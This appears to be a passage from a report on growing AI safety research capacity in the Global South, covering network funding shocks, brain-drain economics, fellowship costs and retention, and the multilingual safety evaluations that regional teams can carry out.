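The network also has $0.4 million in reserve. The largest donor then leaves without notice, and finding a replacement takes 12 months. If the network changes nothing, it loses about $67,000 a month and runs out of money after six months.

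To last the full year, the network has to save $0.4 million and cover the rest from its reserve. Each person it lets go receives three months' pay, so each departure saves $45,000 in the first year. If the network acts immediately and makes all the savings from salaries, nine people have to leave. The benchmark grant pays for eight employees, and the network can't dismiss them without losing that money as well. The nine have to come from the other 12, who probably include most of the managers and anyone working on a problem that no donor has chosen.

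A director who reasonably hopes the donor will change its mind might delay the decision by three months. Each departure would then save only $30,000 by the end of the year, so 14 people would have to leave. Only 12 positions are available to cut, so the network would also have to cut its computing or its partners' grants.

The director could avoid any redundancies by cancelling all the grants to partner teams on the first day, which would save exactly $0.4 million. This would pass the entire loss to the national teams that the network was meant to strengthen, though it might look like the kindest choice from headquarters. The national teams are also likely to have smaller reserves.

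Limiting the share of the budget that any one donor supplied would have helped more than anything the director could do afterwards. If the largest donor had supplied 25% of the budget instead of 40%, the network would have lost $0.5 million and needed to save only $0.1 million beyond what its reserve covered. Three people would have had to leave. Such a limit is hard to keep in the first years, when a network may have only one or two donors and turning down a large grant would seem absurd.

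A notice period is easier to obtain. If the donor had agreed to pay for 12 months after deciding to leave, the network could have kept its staff and reserve while it looked for another donor. A donor government may be unable to promise this if its parliament approves money one year at a time. It could instead pay a year in advance, as the Netherlands and the Gates Foundation did for part of CGIAR's 2026 budget.

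## What studies of brain drain show

A network with secure funding can still lose its researchers to better-paid jobs abroad. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether such departures leave a country with fewer skilled people. Two of the best recent studies, on nurses in the Philippines and programmers in India, found that the chance to emigrate increased the number of skilled people at home. But colleges in both countries could take many more students within a few years, and AI safety training cannot yet grow that fast.

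### The older view and the reply

The first economists to study emigration, in the 1960s, mostly thought it did little harm to the people who stayed. A second group, led by Jagdish Bhagwati in the 1970s, disagreed. *Skilled Migration* (Docquier and Rapoport, 2007) summarises the second group's case. When a doctor emigrates, her country loses an education that taxpayers often paid for, and the taxes she would have paid later. Unskilled workers become less productive when there are fewer skilled people to work with, and foreign companies have less reason to invest. Bhagwati proposed a tax on emigrants' earnings to compensate the countries they had left.

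In these models, trained people could move freely and lost all connection with home once they left. In the simplest version, everyone who trained then left, so further training did not benefit the country.

In the mid-1990s, economists began building models in which visas were scarce. In these models, a nursing student who hopes to emigrate can't be sure of getting a visa, but the higher pay abroad still makes the degree more attractive. So more people enrol, and many of them never leave. There is some direct evidence that students think this way. In one survey of Indian doctors working in Britain, about 30% said the prospect of emigration had affected how hard they studied.

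### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share e of a country's people train, a share p of those people leave, and nobody else emigrates. The skilled share of those who stay is then:

e(1 − p) / (1 − pe)

The top line counts the trained people who stay, and the bottom line counts everyone who stays.

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 people, 40 (4%) train when no one can leave. The border then opens and one in five trained people emigrates. If the prospect of leaving raises the number who train to 60, 12 leave and 48 remain among 988 people, so the skilled share rises to about 4.9%. If only 45 train, nine leave and 36 remain among 991, so the share falls to about 3.6%.

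The formula also gives the break-even point, which rises steeply with the emigration rate.

| Share of trained people who leave | Share who must train to keep 4% at home | Increase in training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 24% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 92% |
| 80% | 17.2% | 331% |

The argument for a gain also depends on how foreign employers and governments choose people. The model treats visas as a lottery among everyone with the right qualification, so an average student has a reason to train. Docquier and Rapoport note that if immigration officials could measure ability perfectly and admitted only the most able, emigration could only reduce skills at home. Students who knew they would not be chosen would have no extra reason to train. In practice, tests are imperfect and students discover their abilities gradually, so some incentive remains.

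### Comparisons across countries

*Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* (Beine, Docquier and Rapoport, 2008) compared 127 countries and found that better prospects for skilled emigrants led more people to get an education. It then estimated how many skilled people each country would have had if its graduates had emigrated only as often as its less-educated workers. By this estimate, countries with few graduates and low emigration rates gained skilled people. More countries lost than gained, and the losses tended to be larger than the gains. But China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all gained, so the developing world as a whole ended up with more skilled people.

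A newer model gives more favorable results. *Selective Migration and Economic Development* (Cha'Ngom, Deuster and colleagues, 2023) covers 174 countries and accounts for the cost of moving between each pair. It estimates that emigration raised the skilled share of the population in 101 countries if people had only ten years to adjust, and in 128 in the long run. All 58 low-income and lower-middle-income countries except Bolivia gained in the long run.

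This result comes partly from Cha'Ngom and colleagues' assumption that education responds to emigration as strongly as it did on average in countries of similar income. Education may respond much less in a country whose universities are already full.

Frédéric Docquier, who worked on both studies, judged in IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* (2014) that emigration was above the level that would maximise income in the vast majority of developing countries, with many more losers than winners. A country can be above that level and still do better than it would with no emigration, which explains some of the difference. The rest shows how much these estimates depend on the method. They are too uncertain for a funder to judge from them whether Malawi or Senegal has gained or lost.

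### Nurses in the Philippines

Sudden changes in visa rules give better evidence, because they alter people's chances of leaving for reasons unrelated to conditions at home. In 2000 the United States released unused visas and loosened its per-country limits. The number of Filipino nurses moving there rose from fewer than 2,000 that year to about 7,000 in 2006. The extra visas ran out in February 2007, and the number fell to about 2,000.

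In *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (2021), Abarcar and Theoharides compared provinces that had long sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few. Nursing enrolment rose faster in the first group after 2000 and fell back after 2007. Any explanation other than migration would have to account for both the rise and the fall.

The number of nursing students in the Philippines grew from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006. Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that for each additional nurse who left for the United States, about nine people gained a nursing licence in the Philippines. American nurses earned about 13 times as much as college-educated workers in the Philippines, so even a small chance of a visa could justify the cost of a nursing degree.

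The gain had drawbacks. Before the expansion, 58% of candidates passed the licensing exam, but only about 38% of the extra candidates did. Either the new students were weaker or the new programmes were worse. Most of the extra students appear to have switched from other subjects, so some of the new nurses might otherwise have become accountants or teachers. Many had also counted on the extra visas, which ended before they graduated. The number of nursing graduates peaked at about 113,000 in 2009, two years after the visas ended.

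Nursing education could expand because private colleges that already taught other subjects added nursing programmes. In provinces where fewer colleges could do this, Abarcar and Theoharides found little or no increase in enrolment. An American salary was just as attractive there, but students had few new places to train.

### Programmers in India

American technology companies needed many more programmers in the 1990s. Most of the foreigners they hired came from India on H-1B visas, which are for specialised jobs and have an annual cap. Khanna explains in a Hoover Institution brief that technical enrolment in India surged before the country had much of a software industry, which suggests that students were responding to jobs abroad.

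In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, Khanna and Morales (2024) tested this using changes in the visa cap. They expected the changes to matter most for colleges, regions and occupations with many former students or workers in the United States. When the number of migrants from an occupation in one region rose by 1%, employment in that occupation and region rose by 0.56%. Young workers accounted for most of the increase.

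Khanna and Morales also built a model of the Indian and American economies and compared the real H-1B programme with one that admitted half as many Indians between 1995 and 2010. In the model, the real programme raised Indian IT output in 2010 by 25% and American IT output by 1%. These figures are less certain than the effect on jobs because they depend on the whole model. The most useful result for other fields is that India's gain became a loss when people in the model could not change occupation in response to migration.

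Indian software companies could also hire people who had trained for jobs in America but stayed in India, and those who had gone and come back. A country that trained as many programmers but had no growing software industry would have benefited much less.

### What other natural experiments add

Studies of other countries also find gains, though often smaller ones. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, report that when the British Army began to require more education from its Gurkha recruits, eligible young men in Nepal stayed in school for over a year longer on average. Few of them were recruited, so most of this education remained in Nepal. In Fiji, discrimination against ethnic Indians led more of them to study so that they could emigrate. Fiji gained about 1.1 skilled workers for each one who left, while the Philippines gained nine nurses for each one who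 left.

Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, reviewed this literature for *Science* and concluded that the chance to migrate often increases skills in the country of origin. The reviewers include Theoharides and Khanna, whose own work is among the studies reviewed. Even so, these studies are much stronger than the older comparisons between countries. Batista and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research concerns large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines, and that a rise in the number of nurses doesn't show that the country needed more nurses.

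Evidence on African health workers casts doubt on the idea that stopping emigration would solve a shortage. A study of 53 African countries found that higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce their numbers at home. When the Nigerian government sent new doctors to randomly chosen rural communities, infant deaths fell sharply. The rural shortage came largely from conditions inside Nigeria that kept doctors in the cities.

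### Money, return and collaboration

Emigrants can still help their home countries, and the money they send home is the easiest contribution to measure. In the survey of Indian doctors in Britain, 45% sent money to India, and those who did sent an average of 16% of their income. In many of the countries that Cha'Ngom and colleagues studied, these transfers raised incomes more than any other effect of emigration. But the money a researcher sends to her parents in Lagos doesn't pay an evaluator's salary there. To do that, emigrants would have to pool their money, as associations of Galician emigrants in Latin America did to build schools in Spain. Literacy in Galicia fell at first, and the benefits took decades to appear.

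When researchers return home, the benefit to a research team is more direct. Batista and colleagues cite a study which found that African scientists who trained in the United States and went home caused their colleagues who had never left to publish 12% more. Fulbright fellows, whose American scholarships require them to return, received 90% more citations in their home countries than a comparison group.

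Few emigrant scientists return unless their home country has opportunities for them. Less than a fifth of the Taiwanese who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in the 1970s went back. The proportion rose to about two-thirds in the 1990s, after two decades of rapid economic growth. Docquier and Rapoport conclude that the return of skilled emigrants is more often a result of growth than a cause of it. AI safety networks should therefore not count on emigrants coming home to found the first laboratory, though some may join one that already exists.

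Remote collaboration avoids this difficulty, but the evidence for it is mixed. One study found that Chinese scholars who had worked abroad had 7.3% more collaborators than those who had not. But in the countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, cross-border collaboration fell when researchers with foreign contacts moved west. Their former colleagues had apparently depended on them for introductions. An African laboratory with one well-connected director could have the same problem if the director left.

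### Small countries

In 2010 about 4% of graduates from countries with more than 25 million people lived in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. For countries with fewer than 2.5 million people the figure was 22%, and it has reached 70 or 80% in some Caribbean and Pacific islands. In the break-even table, a country with a rate of 80% breaks even only if more than four times as many people train.

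Most small countries cannot educate people to degree level at home. In one survey, every educated emigrant from Tonga and Micronesia had taken a bachelor's degree abroad. Small countries also offer fewer kinds of job to those who stay, and must spread the cost of public services over the remaining taxpayers. On cautious assumptions, Cha'Ngom and colleagues estimate that emigration reduced income per worker by more than 5% in seven small states, including Barbados, Mauritius, Grenada and Suriname.

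Country size doesn't fully explain the results, since Fiji gained despite having fewer than a million people. But an AI safety network can't assume that a result from India will hold in a country with two universities. AI safety is comparable to a very small country in this respect, since the staff estimate from earlier in the decade was about 600 technical researchers worldwide.

### AI researchers and the new visa rules

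Nobody publishes reliable figures on the migration of AI safety researchers, so the best available data cover AI researchers in general. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where leading researchers at a major AI conference had studied and where they worked. In 2019 nearly all of those with a first degree from India had gone abroad. By 2022 that share had fallen to about four in five. The sample included too few Africans or Latin Americans to draw firm conclusions about either region.

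Stanford HAI's 2026 index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. The decline began long before the current visa rules. Some of the people who would once have moved there may have stayed at home, but others probably went to Canada, Europe or the Gulf, which would not help their home countries.

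American visa policy became much stricter in 2025. In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, for one year unless he extended it. Later guidance exempted people already in the country who were changing from a student visa. For 2026 the government replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that gives applicants at the highest of four wage levels four entries and those at the lowest one. From January 2026 the United States suspended most new student and exchange visas for citizens of several African countries, including Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and Malawi.

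Britain made a similar but milder change. In July 2025 it raised the usual minimum salary for a Skilled Worker visa from £38,700 to £41,700 and closed the route to most jobs below graduate level. From January 2027 most foreign graduates of British universities will be able to stay for 18 months, instead of two years, to look for work. The government has made it easier for graduates of the world's highest-ranked universities to come, but hardly any African universities are on such lists.

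It is too early for a good study of how these rules affect training in the countries of origin. The brain drain model suggests that a stricter rule will at first keep some trained people at home, but that after a few years fewer students may choose the subject, because the chance of a foreign salary was part of its appeal. India would have had a smaller software industry if the United States had admitted fewer of its programmers.

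The details of the rules may matter more than their overall strictness. The $100,000 payment is a small obstacle for an AI company that wants a particular senior researcher, but it rules out most junior hires from abroad. The weighted lottery also favours senior researchers, as does the American O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap. If experienced researchers can still leave easily and new graduates can't, the country of origin loses its teachers while its students lose much of their incentive to train. The exemption for people already on student visas also rewards people for leaving before their training rather than after it.

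### Whether AI safety could gain

The incentive to train in AI safety is strong. The leading AI companies pay many times what a university in Nairobi or Dhaka can offer, so a student may reasonably think a small chance of such a job is worth several years of study. If the number of training places could grow as it did for nurses, a country could lose some researchers and still have more than it started with.

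For now, the number of experienced supervisors limits how many people can train. A college can teach the basics of machine learning to hundreds of students at once, but someone learning to design an evaluation needs a person who has done it before to question the method, check the results and explain why an answer that looks dangerous may only be an artefact of the prompt. One supervisor can do this properly for only a few people at a time.

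A hypothetical team has three supervisors, who can each take two new trainees a year. It trains six people a year, however many apply. If two trainees emigrate every year, the team still adds four people annually and can continue. If two supervisors emigrate instead, its intake falls by two-thirds, to two trainees a year, and those trainees will need several years before they can supervise anyone.

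In the formula, a shortage of supervisors fixes e at its present level. Any emigration then reduces the skilled share, because no one else can train to replace those who leave. If e stays at 4% and one in five skilled people leave, the skilled share at home falls to 3.2%. If half of the supervisors are among those who leave, e falls to 2% for the next group of trainees and only 1.6% remain. The closest real comparison is the Philippine provinces whose colleges could not add nursing programmes. Those provinces only failed to gain students, though, whereas a safety team that loses its supervisors may have to stop training people altogether.

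Emigration may harm training less in AI safety than in nursing, because supervision in AI safety can be done remotely, whereas a nurse has to learn on a ward. A researcher who has moved to London can still read drafts and review code for a team in Accra. How well this works will depend on her new employer. A university would probably encourage it, but an AI company may restrict what she can discuss and leave her little time.

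The shortage also affects some kinds of work more than others. A machine-learning graduate who speaks Hausa could learn to run an existing test and check the translated questions within a few months, under fairly light supervision. Learning to design new tests or study why a model deceives its users takes years. A region could therefore have a brain gain in people who run evaluations and a brain drain in people who design them. Networks that report only the total number of people they have trained would hide this difference.

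Even with enough supervisors, the people who stay need suitable work. Filipino nurses could look for jobs in local hospitals and Indian programmers could join software firms, but few employers in Africa or Latin America hire AI safety researchers. People who hope to leave may also learn skills that their own country needs less. Batista and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors who hope to emigrate will specialise in the diseases of old age when their own country needs tropical medicine. A student who hopes to join a frontier AI company has a similar reason to study the inner workings of large models instead of the welfare software that a local ministry uses.

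Bonds, split-site degrees and better pay may change who leaves, but none of them directly creates more training places. A new network should first count the people in each country who can supervise others and work out how many trainees they can take. If a country has only one such person, starting a course would be risky until a second has agreed to share the teaching, from abroad if necessary.

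## Training, hiring and keeping safety researchers

A future supervisor in Nairobi or Buenos Aires usually starts with a free course or weekend hackathon, then wins a fellowship, finds a first job and works for several years. Groups in Africa and Latin America now run the first of these steps well, and far more people apply than they can take. Paid jobs are much scarcer, and almost nobody records where trainees work a few years later.

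### From a first course to a senior post

Many people start with no knowledge of the field. At one event, 76% of participants had never heard of AI safety, according to *Chilean AIS Hackathon Retrospective*. Four groups have published enough data to track participants' later progress. AI Safety East Africa is a volunteer group that teaches introductory courses. Condor Camp, a Brazilian-founded programme, ran a camp in South Africa in November 2024. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a 48-hour hackathon in Colombia. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which calls itself the largest such group in Latin America, published a funding appeal titled *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*.

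| Programme | Entered | Next stage | Last stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African courses | 150 applicants | 40 admitted | 22 finished |
| Bogotá hackathon | 179 applicants | 33 attended | 25 submitted a report |
| South African camp | 24 participants | 8 applied for entry-level positions | 2 reached later rounds |
| Buenos Aires hub | 80 people on courses | 20 joined outside fellowships or training | 5 in full-time jobs |

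The early losses are weak evidence about ability. AI Safety East Africa turned people away because it had too few volunteers to teach them, and its founders paid for everything themselves. The Bogotá event cost only $104 per participant, but its organiser had a full-time job and organised it at night and on weekends. Most participants were new to safety research, yet the hub won four of the 13 recognitions judges awarded across the hackathon's 216 entries.

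Condor Camp's surveys suggest that funding becomes a bigger barrier as people learn more about the field. During the camp, the number of participants who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to a safety career fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10. They had presumably learned how few paid positions there are.

The Buenos Aires figures look better, but eight of the outside placements were at ML4Good, a short bootcamp, and some people must have taken more than one programme. The five jobs include those of BAISH's own directors, and the three employers BAISH names are all foreign organisations. BAISH could hire hardly anyone because its grants ruled out salaries. Sixteen volunteers ran it, and the directors paid a part-time operations lead out of their own donations.

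University research places are also scarce, especially for doctoral students. *About the Hub*, from the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, lists research opportunities in Cape Town for 15 honours students (in the year after a first degree), four master's students and one doctoral student. Every university has fewer places at higher levels, but one doctoral place produces at most one new supervisor, and that takes several years.

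Even a doctorate may not lead to a permanent job. *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2024), which covers all disciplines, found that one in four had held several postdoctoral positions in a row. Those who planned to leave the country mostly wanted better job opportunities, but foreigners also had trouble with visas. A regional hub should plan for both problems, since a Kenyan who trains in Cape Town may be unable to stay there.

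### What fellowships cost and what happens to their alumni

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought researchers to Cape Town for three months in early 2026. AI Safety South Africa, which ran it, put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of this, research managers' pay 9% and computing 2%. The group had money for six fellows when it published the budget and eventually accepted ten, from more than 1,000 applicants.

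These ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The programme was therefore partly an attempt to make Cape Town an international centre, including for people who cannot easily get American or British visas. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a recruitment notice, reserved at least 30% of places for South Africans and mentioned possible later positions at the university's safety hub. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes the fellows' research but not their later jobs. The fellows finished only in April, so a retention figure would mean little yet.

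Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place is especially important for a programme that accepts one applicant in a hundred. Following 20 or 30 of those applicants would take little more than an annual email to each.

AI Safety South Africa has also run two introductory courses with over 100 participants each, and says it has helped at least ten people move into the field. Its $134,000 grant from Britain's AI Security Institute may do more to keep researchers in the field than another course would, because it pays for research on evaluation methods. A second fellowship was due to bring about 20 researchers to the city from November 2026, according to PIBBSS (2026), an organisation that draws people from other disciplines into AI safety. The fellowship accepts doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from any country. They could help supervise local students, but only until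 February.

In 2024, ILINA, a Nairobi-based programme for young Africans, offered a 12-week seminar followed by a part-time project of about three months, and promised each fellow $3,500 (ILINA Program, 2024). In a later proposal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it requested $12,000 per fellow to match similar programmes elsewhere. ILINA reports that alumni have joined other fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but doesn't say how many did so or how many work in Africa.

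Argentina's AISAR scholarships are a cheaper model. They pay advanced students $600 a month plus a computing budget, according to BAISH, so six months of stipends cost $3,600 per student. The students work part-time with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires and don't need flights or accommodation. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for the scheme, which took six scholars in 2025 and planned to take 15 next. One of its two organisers, Agustín Martinez Suñé, had been a PIBBSS fellow in 2024, so at least one foreign fellowship has helped to create training places in Argentina.

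Programmes in Asia mostly report how many people they reach. AI Safety Asia (2026) reports reaching more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 countries since 2024, but this figure doesn't measure their later careers. It also started a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and officials in Southeast Asia (Civic Tech Field Guide, *AISA Governance Academy*). AI Safety India offered a free ten-week online course in groups of five to ten. At IIT Madras, RBCDSAI's *Post Baccalaureate Fellowships* advertises that many alumni work in top research laboratories or study at leading universities worldwide. This is good for the fellows, but it may mean India loses many of them.

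Other programmes aim to send people abroad. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024) offered three to six months in person at organisations such as Britain's safety institute, with a chance to stay on. In contrast, a fellowship at Strathmore University in Nairobi trains people who already have government jobs to return to. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026) reports two completed cohorts of policymakers and regulators, who are learning to govern AI rather than test it.

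Fellows in London or San Francisco more often have funding or a job when their fellowship ends. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. An unofficial guide, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, reports that over 40% of Anthropic's first fellows joined the company full-time.

No comparable programme in Africa, Latin America or South Asia appears to have published the share of its trainees still doing safety work in the region after two years. Such figures are also lacking for machine learning in general. Deep Learning Indaba was founded in 2017, but its *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026) describes itself as a baseline for tracking careers.

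### Ways of keeping people

Other fields started trying to keep their researchers much earlier. The African Economic Research Consortium (AERC) grew out of a project of Canada's IDRC, which now funds AI4D, and began in Nairobi in 1988. No university in the region could teach every advanced subject, so students on AERC's joint master's programme stayed enrolled at their home universities and met in one place for specialised courses. AERC also gave working economists small research grants and had them present their results to one another twice a year. Many of these economists would otherwise have spent their research time consulting to supplement their university salaries.

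AERC has long reported that most of its graduates work in Africa. That can't be due only to its teaching, since graduates could find jobs at central banks, finance ministries and universities. A safety consortium could copy the shared courses quite easily, but it would have more trouble finding comparable employers for its graduates.

CARTA, the Consortium for Advanced Research Training in Africa, trains doctoral students in public and population health. Most already teach at one of its member universities. They keep those posts while they study, and attend a series of seminars with other fellows. CARTA has reported that nearly all its graduates remained in Africa. People with a job to return to are more likely to stay anyway, so this is weaker evidence that the seminars help keep graduates in Africa, but it supports choosing students who already have posts.

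The two consortia avoid the risk that students sent abroad for a whole degree will not return. *Beyond Ethics* (2025) cites figures showing that 89% of Indian and 91% of Chinese graduates of AI-related programmes in the United States were still there five years later. In a split-site doctorate, a student registers at home and spends only part of the time at a foreign university. Sweden has funded many of these doctorates at Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique, where most of the graduates stayed on the staff. Many had been lecturers there before they began, so comparing them with the foreign graduates in the United States exaggerates the effect of the split-site arrangement.

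The evidence for return grants is better. Malaysia offers skilled citizens abroad a lower income tax rate for five years if they come home. World Bank economists compared applicants who narrowly met the programme's criteria with those who narrowly missed them. Approval made return about 40% more likely among applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no clear effect on those without one. The extra tax the scheme brought in roughly covered its cost. Argentina's RAICES programme helped bring home more than 1,000 scientists after 2003, many of them to posts at the national research council. Deep cuts to public science since late 2023 have made those posts much less attractive.

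A service bond requires trainees to work in a certain place for some years or repay the cost of their training. Till Bärnighausen and David Bloom reviewed such schemes for health workers in 2009 and found that about seven in ten participants served as agreed. Participants were more likely than other health workers to remain in underserved areas in the long run, though less likely to stay at their first post. Most of the schemes were in the United States, where courts can enforce the debt. A small African network could hardly pursue a former fellow in California, and an AI company could easily repay $20,500 for a recruit. A bond could also trap someone in a job with no computer budget, so it is fair only if the employer has obligations too.

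Joint appointments let a researcher divide her time between a home institution and a foreign one. Measurements of their effect on retention are hard to find. Cecil Abungu has an informal version of this arrangement, coordinating ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Jam Kraprayoon called for talent-sharing schemes between countries, which could formalize such arrangements. A contract should state how many students the researcher will supervise, or the better-paid job is likely to take most of her time.

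Some money can go directly to supervisors. AI4D (2026) describes scholarships for women in seven African countries. They help doctoral candidates finish their degrees, and they pay early-career academics to do research and supervise master's students. The scholarships cover AI in general, but the same design would suit AI safety.

### How large a team can become

If a network trains the same number of people every year and staff leave at a constant rate, its size eventually settles at:

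steady staff = trainees per year × share who take local posts ÷ share of staff who leave each year

If 20 people train each year, half of them take local posts, and a quarter of the staff leave annually, the team settles at 40, with 10 people joining and 10 leaving each year. Either doubling the number of trainees or halving the leaving rate raises the steady size to 80, but 20 people leave each year in the first case and 10 in the second.

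| | Staff after five years, starting from none | Steady staff | Steady staff with over five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trainees, 25% leave | 31 | 40 | 9 |
| 40 trainees, 25% leave | 61 | 80 | 19 |
| 20 trainees, 12.5% leave | 39 | 80 | 41 |

Training more people makes the team grow faster, but keeping them longer eventually gives it more than twice as many experienced staff, who can supervise others. A network that needs many people for a large testing project next year should therefore expand its courses, while one that is short of supervisors should spend first on keeping the few it has.

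Training 20 more people would cost $410,000 a year at Cape Town's cost per fellow. Spread over 80 staff, the same sum would give each person about $5,100, or 14% on top of a $36,000 salary. Keeping staff is cheaper than training more people if a benefit of that size, such as higher pay, a computing budget or help with housing, would cut departures by more than half. But 20 more trainees would cost only $72,000 in stipends at AISAR's rate of $3,600 per student. That is $900 per member of staff, and few people would turn down a foreign job for that amount.

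Salaries cost far more than either. At $36,000 per salary, a team of 80 costs $1.44 million a year more than a team of 40. If the network can afford only 40 posts, doubling its intake will just halve the share of trainees who get one. The formula doesn't account for this because that share is fixed in it. It also gives every researcher the same chance of leaving, although the most experienced probably get the best offers.

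### Pay and remote work

In its appeal, BAISH budgeted $3,000 a month for senior staff in Buenos Aires. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month, according to Almeida (2026) in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*. The fellows are still in training but receive more than five times what BAISH budgeted for senior staff. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers work abroad, and note that large technology companies offer better resources as well as higher pay.

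No regional network can match these offers, and a 14% raise would barely narrow the gap. But many people leave because their contract has ended or because they cannot do their work. Grace Chege, an ILINA researcher who spoke at the Brookings event, listed shortages of computing power, electricity, internet access and funding for safety work in Africa. A three-year contract and a reliable computing account could keep some people who never had an offer from San Francisco. A network should ask departing staff where they are going and why, because higher pay would do little to keep someone who is leaving over a one-year contract.

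Remote work for a foreign employer can keep researchers in the region on salaries closer to foreign ones. They pay taxes and spend money locally, and can meet students in person. But they make local jobs harder to fill, because other researchers in the city learn what they could earn. Their employers also choose their research questions, and a local ministry can't ask them to test its software. Retention figures should count these researchers separately. A network that counts them as local staff may appear to have a strong team when it has nobody available for regional work.

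Networks could still use remote researchers as part-time supervisors. A university might pay one for half a day a week to supervise two students, with the employer's written permission. At local rates, this would cost about a tenth of a full-time salary and add as many training places as a new full-time supervisor who takes two students a year. The arrangement would last only as long as employers allowed it, and frontier companies have reasons to be cautious about outside research.

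### Whether to stay or leave

Organisers in Latin America disagree about what local talent should do. Some want to help people join existing organisations in the United States and Europe, where the experienced mentors are. This approach is the easiest to start because it needs no new laboratory, but it depends on foreign donors. Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, two of the region's best-known ways into the field, have both closed.

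Others want the region to build its own institutions, computing centres and models because they think a country can't shape technology it doesn't have. Latam-GPT, an open language model coordinated by a Chilean centre, follows this approach, though the project is meant more for cultural representation and independence than for safety. A separate system gives researchers somewhere to work, but it is expensive and could isolate them from the companies whose models most people use.

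A third group wants to adapt foreign methods to local problems and then influence the field abroad. Some Brazilians call this *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, after the 1920s modernists who proposed to devour European culture and make something new from it. For example, a team in Goiás has applied the American practice of red-teaming in Portuguese, using prompts about different minority groups. This approach suits a small region best because it makes local knowledge an advantage and doesn't require a frontier model. But it still needs permanent jobs, which most of the region's safety groups lack.

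The case for leaving is that the important decisions are made elsewhere. If the greatest danger comes from a few frontier models, a researcher inside one of the companies might correct a fault before a billion people use the system, while in Bogotá she might find it only after release and have nobody to report it to. Someone who wants to reduce harm to people everywhere, including Colombians, could reasonably conclude that she should move. Effective altruists, who try to direct careers and donations to where they do the most good, fund much of the training in the region and often find this argument persuasive.

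However, the difference a researcher makes depends on who would otherwise do the job. A company with hundreds of strong applicants can hire someone nearly as good if she declines, but if she is one of three supervisors on her team at home, her leaving removes a third of its training places, perhaps for years. The argument for leaving is therefore strongest for someone whose skills are rare even in San Francisco, or for a new graduate whom nobody at home can supervise. It is weaker for an experienced evaluator who works on harms in local languages.

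The choice doesn't have to be permanent, either. A researcher could spend three years at a frontier company, learning how developers test models and making contacts that no regional programme can provide. But she will find it harder to return as her salary rises and her family settles, and the Malaysian evidence suggests that she will need a job offer first. A network could keep a post open for her, or at least agree on a date to discuss one. Because some people will never come back, it would also have to train a second supervisor before the first one leaves.

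## Which safety evaluations regional teams can carry out

Researchers can do much of today's evaluation work from Nairobi or Bogotá, without joining a frontier company. They may do some of it better than the company would, because it depends on languages, laws and institutions they know. Other tests require access to models that developers have not yet released, and training more people does not provide that access.

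### Four levels of access

| What the work needs | Examples | Main obstacle for a regional team |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers and local knowledge | Writing test questions, grading answers, auditing a welfare system from its records | Pay for skilled people, permission to see records |
| Open-weight models and ordinary computing | Comparing many models, studying their inner workings, retraining them | Rented chips and engineers |
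| Paid access to closed models | Testing the chatbots that most people use | Price, usage rules, sudden changes |
| Privileged access | Testing a model before release or without its safeguards | The developer's consent |

Free software helps with the middle two levels. For example, *LSR* (2026) uses the British institute's Inspect tool to test whether models refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

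Open-weight models also let a team fix the safety problems it finds. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusts only those. Changing about 3% of the model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages studied without reducing its general ability.

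### A multilingual test, step by step

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, tested how models handle harmful requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and isiZulu. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They chose ten categories of harm, drawing on an existing English test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and two specialists in African AI governance.
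2. They had Grok 3, a model from xAI, describe about 500 situations per language in English, each set in a country where people speak it. Three native speakers from that country judged whether the situations were plausible and culturally authentic.
3. Grok wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation, or about 2,000 per language. Because both kinds concern the same topic, a model can't score well by refusing everything about elections, for instance.
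4. Three native speakers independently labelled each request safe or unsafe.
5. Google's software translated the requests, and speakers corrected unnatural phrasing and changes of meaning.
6. The team gave the requests to open models, closed models and guardrails, which are models that screen requests for harm.
7. Another model graded 2,500 answers from each model, and people checked a sample.
8. The team compared the scores with those for the same requests in English.

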